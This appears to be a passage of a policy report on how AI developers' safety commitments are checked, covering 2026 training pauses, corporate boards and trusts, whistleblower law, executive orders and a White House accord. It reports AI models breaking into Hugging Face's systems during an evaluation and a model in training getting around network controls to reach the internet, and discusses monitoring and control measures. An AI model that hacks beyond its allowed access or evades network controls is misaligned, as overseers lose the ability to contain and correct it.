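A conditional promise could work without a penalty. If A can convince B that it will hold only if B does, B gets 3 by holding and 2 by not holding, so it holds. This is the best argument for tying safety promises to competitors' behaviour. But A has to see what B is doing, and a company's training runs and internal use of its models are hard to observe from outside. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in a Greek technology publication, reports OpenAI's complaint that it must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories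 apply comparable standards.

The game also leaves out accidents. A developer that expected releasing an unready model to cost it more than 1 in lawsuits, repairs or lost customers would hold the model back even without a rule. If a recent accident makes that cost easier to imagine, a company may become more cautious without changing its policy.

### What outside reviewers found

Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave no company a grade above C+. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

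A single grade combines many judgments, and a company that publishes every amendment gives reviewers more to criticise than one that publishes little. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do support the finding, though. The index also appeared before OpenAI announced that summer's pauses, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect them.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had made the models less likely than usual to refuse to help with hacking.

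OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next major model, were still waiting for better security.

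A second halt followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The company gave this example in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November.

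Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made the decision independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom, which cited a report by the news site TechCrunch.

These pauses are the best evidence that developers will accept a loss for safety without a legal order. OpenAI says that stopping put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that tighter security imposed great costs and long delays on its research. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These figures and descriptions are the company's own, but holding back a model also has an obvious commercial cost.

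At least two of OpenAI's training pauses have ended. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold. The September halt ended after 11 days. In mid-November OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

Every training pause of known length lasted six weeks or less, and training a frontier model can take months. These pauses do not show whether either company would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

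### Frameworks, incidents or outside pressure

OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It imposed its first restrictions immediately after the incident, but did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. The September halt also followed a security failure. So incidents probably caused OpenAI's most abrupt stops.

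The Preparedness Framework did influence how OpenAI handled Astra. Once OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical, it required monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August some Astra training continued under the new controls while other work stopped. OpenAI could argue that the evidence was still preliminary and that the new controls were the safeguards it needed. But the framework had never defined a Critical standard, so the company was judging its work against requirements it was still writing. OpenAI had also written in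 the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still promising an update that would build on and go beyond the framework.

The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's precautions. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and had not monitored every test or training run in which a model used tools. Its framework was organised mainly around the decision to release a model, so it gave less protection against harm a model caused before release.

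Outside pressure may have contributed. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, so OpenAI could not handle it privately. But OpenAI attributed the August slowdown to its own security concerns and did not cite any order from a regulator. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September came nine days after the second halt began.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to attribute, because the company ruled out incidents as the reason. It had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it. Its managers apparently did so after removing the general duty to pause. Repealing a rule therefore does not always end the behaviour the rule required, but it does leave the decision entirely to managers.

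Some of OpenAI's changes have outlasted the pauses. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If OpenAI keeps these measures, the incident will have changed its daily work more than the April 2025 framework did. But OpenAI's management can still amend the procedures, and the company says only that its advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions.

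On 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of development. They argued that shared standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones, as the penalty does in the game. They wanted to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that outsiders cannot check, and its chief scientist acknowledged that such scores are difficult to compare between laboratories. The proposal also did not specify how to enforce the limits.

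## Boards, trusts and employees as a check on developers' management

Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave the final decision to managers. OpenAI and Anthropic also have legal arrangements that allow someone else to overrule those managers when safety conflicts with profit. OpenAI's board used the strongest of these powers in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, but he returned within five days.

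### How safety can overrule profit on paper

Under non-profit control, a charity appoints the company's directors, and the charity's legal duty is to its purpose rather than to investors. A public benefit corporation is an ordinary shareholder-owned company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

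Public benefit corporation status allows directors to give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, accepts almost any balance between the two that informed directors without a personal interest could reasonably strike. Only stockholders can sue over that balance, so a person harmed by a model can't. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

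A company can also let an independent trust elect directors, or give a board committee the power to stop a release. The signatories of the White House Accord promised board committees in September 2026. Other arrangements protect safety staff. A developer can reserve computing power for their research, and a law or contract can forbid managers from punishing them for objecting.

### Five days at OpenAI

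OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no vote on who sat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chairman, and he resigned the same day.

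Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

By the end of Monday, 20 November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and both men returned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

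Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024.

The board had the formal power to act as it did, and WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. But the staff had power in practice, because they could leave. Their threat to leave was believable because Microsoft could employ them, and it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with about one-tenth of its workforce. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

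The crisis is weaker evidence about what happens when a board puts safety first. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, said later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the time, though, the directors gave employees little reason to take their side. A board that explained itself publicly, had a successor ready and had evidence of a specific danger might have kept more of the staff, but it would still have needed many of them to stay.

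### Computing power that never arrived

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, was meant to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

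Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of its total as that total grew. After a tenfold increase, 20 percent of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total. Nobody outside the company could require it to deliver, and the managers who allocated the chips also needed them for products.

Management could also move the people in charge of safety. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI announced neither change at the time. It told Obsolete that it had put governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms to provide both continuity and fresh views.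 But one-year terms give those leaders little security in a dispute with management.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

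The recapitalisation in October 2025 turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and replaced the limits on investors' profits with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation's stake was then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

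Under the attorneys general's conditions, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the stockholders' financial interests, a stricter rule than the balancing required of Anthropic's directors. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and can halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI must also give notice before significantly changing its governance.

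These conditions are harder to remove than a safety framework, because OpenAI cannot dismiss an attorney general. But the boards of the Foundation and the company shared almost all their members when the recapitalisation took effect. Only two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year, and the others would be supervising themselves. A Foundation that tried to replace the chief executive would also still depend on employees and chip suppliers, as the board did in 2023.

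In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sought to undo the recapitalisation, remove Altman and obtain damages of well over $100 billion. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had testified that suspecting a theft was different from knowing one had happened.

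The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk announced an appeal, and SFist reports that an antitrust claim remained unresolved. The recapitalisation therefore stands, but no court has ruled on whether it was proper. A donor who wants to hold a charity to its purpose apparently has to sue early, when there is the least evidence that the charity has abandoned it.

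### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees cannot sell the share or earn anything from it. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic's executives picked the first five, according to a report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

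The Trust's majority has been weaker in practice. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him and his allies.

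According to Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics reports that the founders are likely to control this committee, which would let them block the director who would give the Trust its majority. The Trust also cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and those directors might then face a staff revolt, as OpenAI's board did.

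Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not say how large they were. An author called loops found no such override in the charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Anyone reading only the charter would have overestimated the Trust's independence.

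According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the registration statement shows that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust after the listing. Employees get a vote on special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These votes and the founders' special share eventually expire, which would give the Trust more control. Thezvi expects that change to come too late to matter for the most dangerous AI systems and thinks the Trust looks more like a general governance body than a safety body.

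The Trust can still be useful, because trustees who earn nothing from the share price can ask questions that an investor might not, and managers may avoid a plan they would have to defend to the trustees. But the Trust has most influence when the founders already agree with the trustees or disagree among themselves.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing stockholders sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, a record for an initial public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was still private at the time of the Musk verdict in May. The Free Press Journal said then that OpenAI's listing could be among the largest in the technology industry.

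Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys, so new investors cannot outvote them. A large investor that disliked a safety delay could complain or sell its shares, but could not replace the board.

Listing a public benefit corporation's shares could make it easier for stockholders to sue directors over how they balance profit and public benefit. While the company is private, stockholders need at least 2 percent of the shares to sue, which would be worth about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price. Once it has listed, Delaware law lowers the minimum to shares worth $2 million. Investors could use such a suit to challenge a costly pause or a reckless release, although the law gives directors wide discretion in both cases.

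Anthropic's spending commitments also put pressure on management. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The amount due within a year averages about $8 billion every six weeks, the length of the pre-training delay Anthropic announced in 2026. Not all of that would be wasted in a pause, because the same chips also serve customers. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, so it could afford another short delay, but a long one would be harder to explain to lenders and stockholders.

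On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and release for "as long as is necessary" and would not yield to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The registration statement is more guarded. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but expects any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Amodei's promise is not in the company's charter, and the filing's only warning to investors before they bought shares was a general one that safety might cost them money.

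### Employees can push either way

In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to restore management. In July 2026, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for restraint in developing AI.

Employees would find it harder to slow development by threatening to resign. OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft, and OpenAI's main investor wanted the same outcome as they did. Employees who want slower development do not help their cause by joining a competitor, because they would speed up its work. They would have to stop working on frontier models, or find enough colleagues at several companies to stop at the same time.

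Resignation can still attract attention. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to the departure of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings reached lawmakers. But employees lose access to evidence when they leave, and they can be dismissed if they stay.

On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had fired the week before, publicly disputed their dismissal. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which OpenAI had let examine its internal records. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents'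 reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three researchers feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from its work with METR.

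OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also agreed with the letter's call to keep models monitorable and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

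OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Companies need to protect secrets, including details that would help someone steal a model. But if the employer decides what counts as sensitive, investigates the breach and chooses the punishment, outsiders cannot distinguish a justified dismissal from a retaliatory one. Either kind may make other employees more cautious with outside evaluators.

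### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Contracts have also discouraged former employees from speaking out. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

California's SB 53 adds a legal protection that managers cannot repeal. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous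 internal channel for reports.

If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps with the main difficulty in the OpenAI dispute because the employer has to give its reasons.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator such as METR, because METR is a private organisation. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might qualify for protection, but only if he reasonably believed that the danger was serious enough. An employee who is unsure has to guess how a court would judge that belief.

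### When AI does more of the research

Employees have power over management because a developer cannot easily replace them. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has 500 equally productive researchers and 400 threaten to leave. If people do all the research, their departure would cut output by 80 percent. If AI does three-quarters of the research without human help, Larkfield would lose only 80 percent of the remaining quarter. That is 20 percent of its total output, a loss the chief executive could accept and let them leave.

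The threat would still work if the AI needed people at a crucial stage. If Larkfield could not use any result until one of the 500 researchers had checked it, losing 400 of them might delay nearly everything. Automation could therefore make a small group of employees more powerful for a time, even as it weakened the rest. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue per employee, so it could pay a great deal to keep the few it needed most. thezvi reads the company's registration statement as making AI that improves its own successors the core of the business plan.

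OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because they could not run the company without its staff. If AI systems could keep a company running, its board might gain power, because a mass resignation would be less of a threat. Control of the weights and computing power would then matter more. But a chief executive who held that control could also ignore the staff, and fewer employees would be in a position to notice a danger and tell the board.

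## Executive orders, government institutes and voluntary accords

A government can impose safety duties that a developer's managers cannot cancel. In the United States, however, most federal rules for frontier AI have come from presidents rather than Congress, and a new president can revoke them.

### Why executive rules are easy to make and undo

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, but can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute provides. A successor can revoke the order with a signature, without having to show that it failed. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, praised the first major AI order in 2023 but warned that there were limits to what the executive branch could do on its own and wanted Congress to legislate, according to GovCIO's *White House Aims to Cut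 AI Risks to National Security*.

Presidents have much less power over rules made by other lawmakers. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court because he wanted to stop them, as Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On Ensuring A National Policy Framework* explains.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The legal basis for its reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act allows the Commerce Department to survey companies about their industrial capacity. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), officials planned to use this power to collect regular reports on AI.

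The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to impose the reporting duty within 90 days. Developers had to report any current or planned training of a model that used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

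The reporting section required developers to inform the government but gave it no power to stop a training run or a release. A developer could have reported an alarming test result and released the model the next day without violating the section.

Officials then tried to put the duty into a regulation, which would have been harder to remove because an agency usually has to consult the public and give reasons before repealing one. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024, FedScoop reports. In September it proposed quarterly reports covering developers' plans for the following six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Public comments closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, lists the proposal with no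 effective date.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The same action rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) said that Biden's order had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. The order had lasted less than 15 months. It was revoked because the government changed, without any developer having to defy it first. A duty to send reports burdens a developer far less than a duty to pause, so even light rules should not be assumed safe from repeal.

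### What outlived the order

Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a second one telling officials to review every action taken under it, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. The American Immigration Lawyers Association could not tell at first whether certain visa policies for skilled workers would survive.

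Some of the order's technical content lasted. The order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, for guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. NIST published the guidance in July 2024, and companies can follow it whoever is president. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations also reappeared in SB 53, a 2025 California statute, which a president cannot revoke.

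### Safety institutes with new names and missions

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Neither had a statute of its own. In August 2024 the US institute, which was part of NIST, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other frontier developers.

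Governments can convert an existing institute to new purposes, as Britain and the United States did in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers told it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

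The changes had drawbacks. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of government. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. An institute that focuses on outside attackers could give less attention to models that cause harm on their own.

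But both institutes kept testing models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the renamed US centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the session. The British institute kept its chair and its testing software. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, a problem that its new name seemed to leave out.

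The new missions may have saved the institutes. A government that disliked the word "safety" still wanted to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and it needed experts to find out. The institutes' expertise survived because it was useful to the new ministers, who therefore also decide what the experts look for.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

Biden's White House had also asked companies for voluntary promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and label AI-generated images and sound. There was no penalty for breaking these promises and no system for checking whether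 companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

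The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but many got those points automatically because they made no image or sound models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

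A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Firms have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish what they did. Some of the companies also barely develop their own models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three security points, so a company can disclose something useful about its protections without compromising them.

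High scores are also hard to interpret. It is unclear whether the commitments changed companies' conduct, because there is no comparison with what they would have done otherwise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done this anyway to attract customers. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, which bears much more directly on power within a company. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the second group 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is simply because the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better.

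Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order left developers' voluntary commitments in place, as Wang and colleagues point out. But nobody enforces these commitments, so they were easy to leave alone. Rost considers them the weakest institutional design among the six arrangements he compared.

### Voluntary testing before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that revived part of the policy he had repealed sixteen months earlier. By then, the administration was worried about models that could break into computer systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, would decide which models were capable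 enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order expressly ruled out any reading that would make a licence or permit compulsory.

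Biden's 2023 reporting duty applied to every developer above a computing threshold and began when the company planned a training run. Under the 2026 scheme, the government might examine the model itself, which can reveal more than a written report, but only if the developer agrees. A model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not count as a covered model. A developer could also use a covered model internally for months before the 30 days began.

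The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. However, the government has other ways to act if a developer refuses. The service also reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies that expect such intervention may prefer to cooperate early, so the scheme could attract more participants than its wording suggests.

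### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump's administration now uses for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

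Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
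- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The Accord has no sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports doubts about how strict and clear the controls are. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, and these auditors can apply different standards. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the terms do not require anyone to publish the findings.

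CNA (2026) reports that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce the internal controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also said they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

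These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. After 31 December, a journalist can ask a company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy. But a company could meet every deadline with an auditor who sees very little and a committee that meets once. Only an expensive disagreement between an auditor and a chief executive will show whether the auditor and committee have any power.

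### Why the Accord may still matter

The Accord covers training as well as release, and some of the 2026 break-ins happened during training. Safety staff who want more monitoring can also point out that their company's leader signed the Accord in front of the president.

A company that breaks its promises could face legal consequences even though the Accord provides none. The Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating several AI companies, can act against firms that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety might count as deception. The Accord also says it may make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Legislators would then have a working model to copy, but companies could argue that the voluntary version had made a law unnecessary.

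It could be most useful for helping rivals coordinate. In the game described in the section on safety frameworks, a conditional promise to wait worked only if each developer could see what the other was doing. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and auditors who applied the same standards could give each company some confidence in the others.

American antitrust law makes this difficult because it restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. An agreement to delay new products, which the game requires, would probably be harder to defend than an agreement on how to audit a model.

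The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims if they follow its procedures. A president who wanted developers to slow down together could try to use that power without waiting for Congress. The agreement would still depend on presidential support, so a successor could let it lapse.

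### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and a safety rule can conflict with how they want to use it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to remove safeguards that limited military use of its models. Duffy and Eadicicco report that Anthropic refused to let its models control weapons, because it considered them too unreliable, or carry out mass surveillance of Americans, because no law yet governed such use.

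Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract and to label the company a supply chain risk, which could prevent defence contractors from using its products in their military work. He also planned to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove some of its safety measures. Biden had used the same Act in 2023 to make developers report on their safety measures, and neither purpose required amending it.

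A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and legislatures normally decide how armed forces may act, and a private supplier has no democratic mandate to set military policy. The argument is weaker where legislators have not yet set any limits, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. Removing the supplier's rule there leaves the decision to the official who wants to use the product.

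Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different procurement law while that case continued. Both rulings were provisional and left open how far the government may go to punish a supplier for its safety rules.

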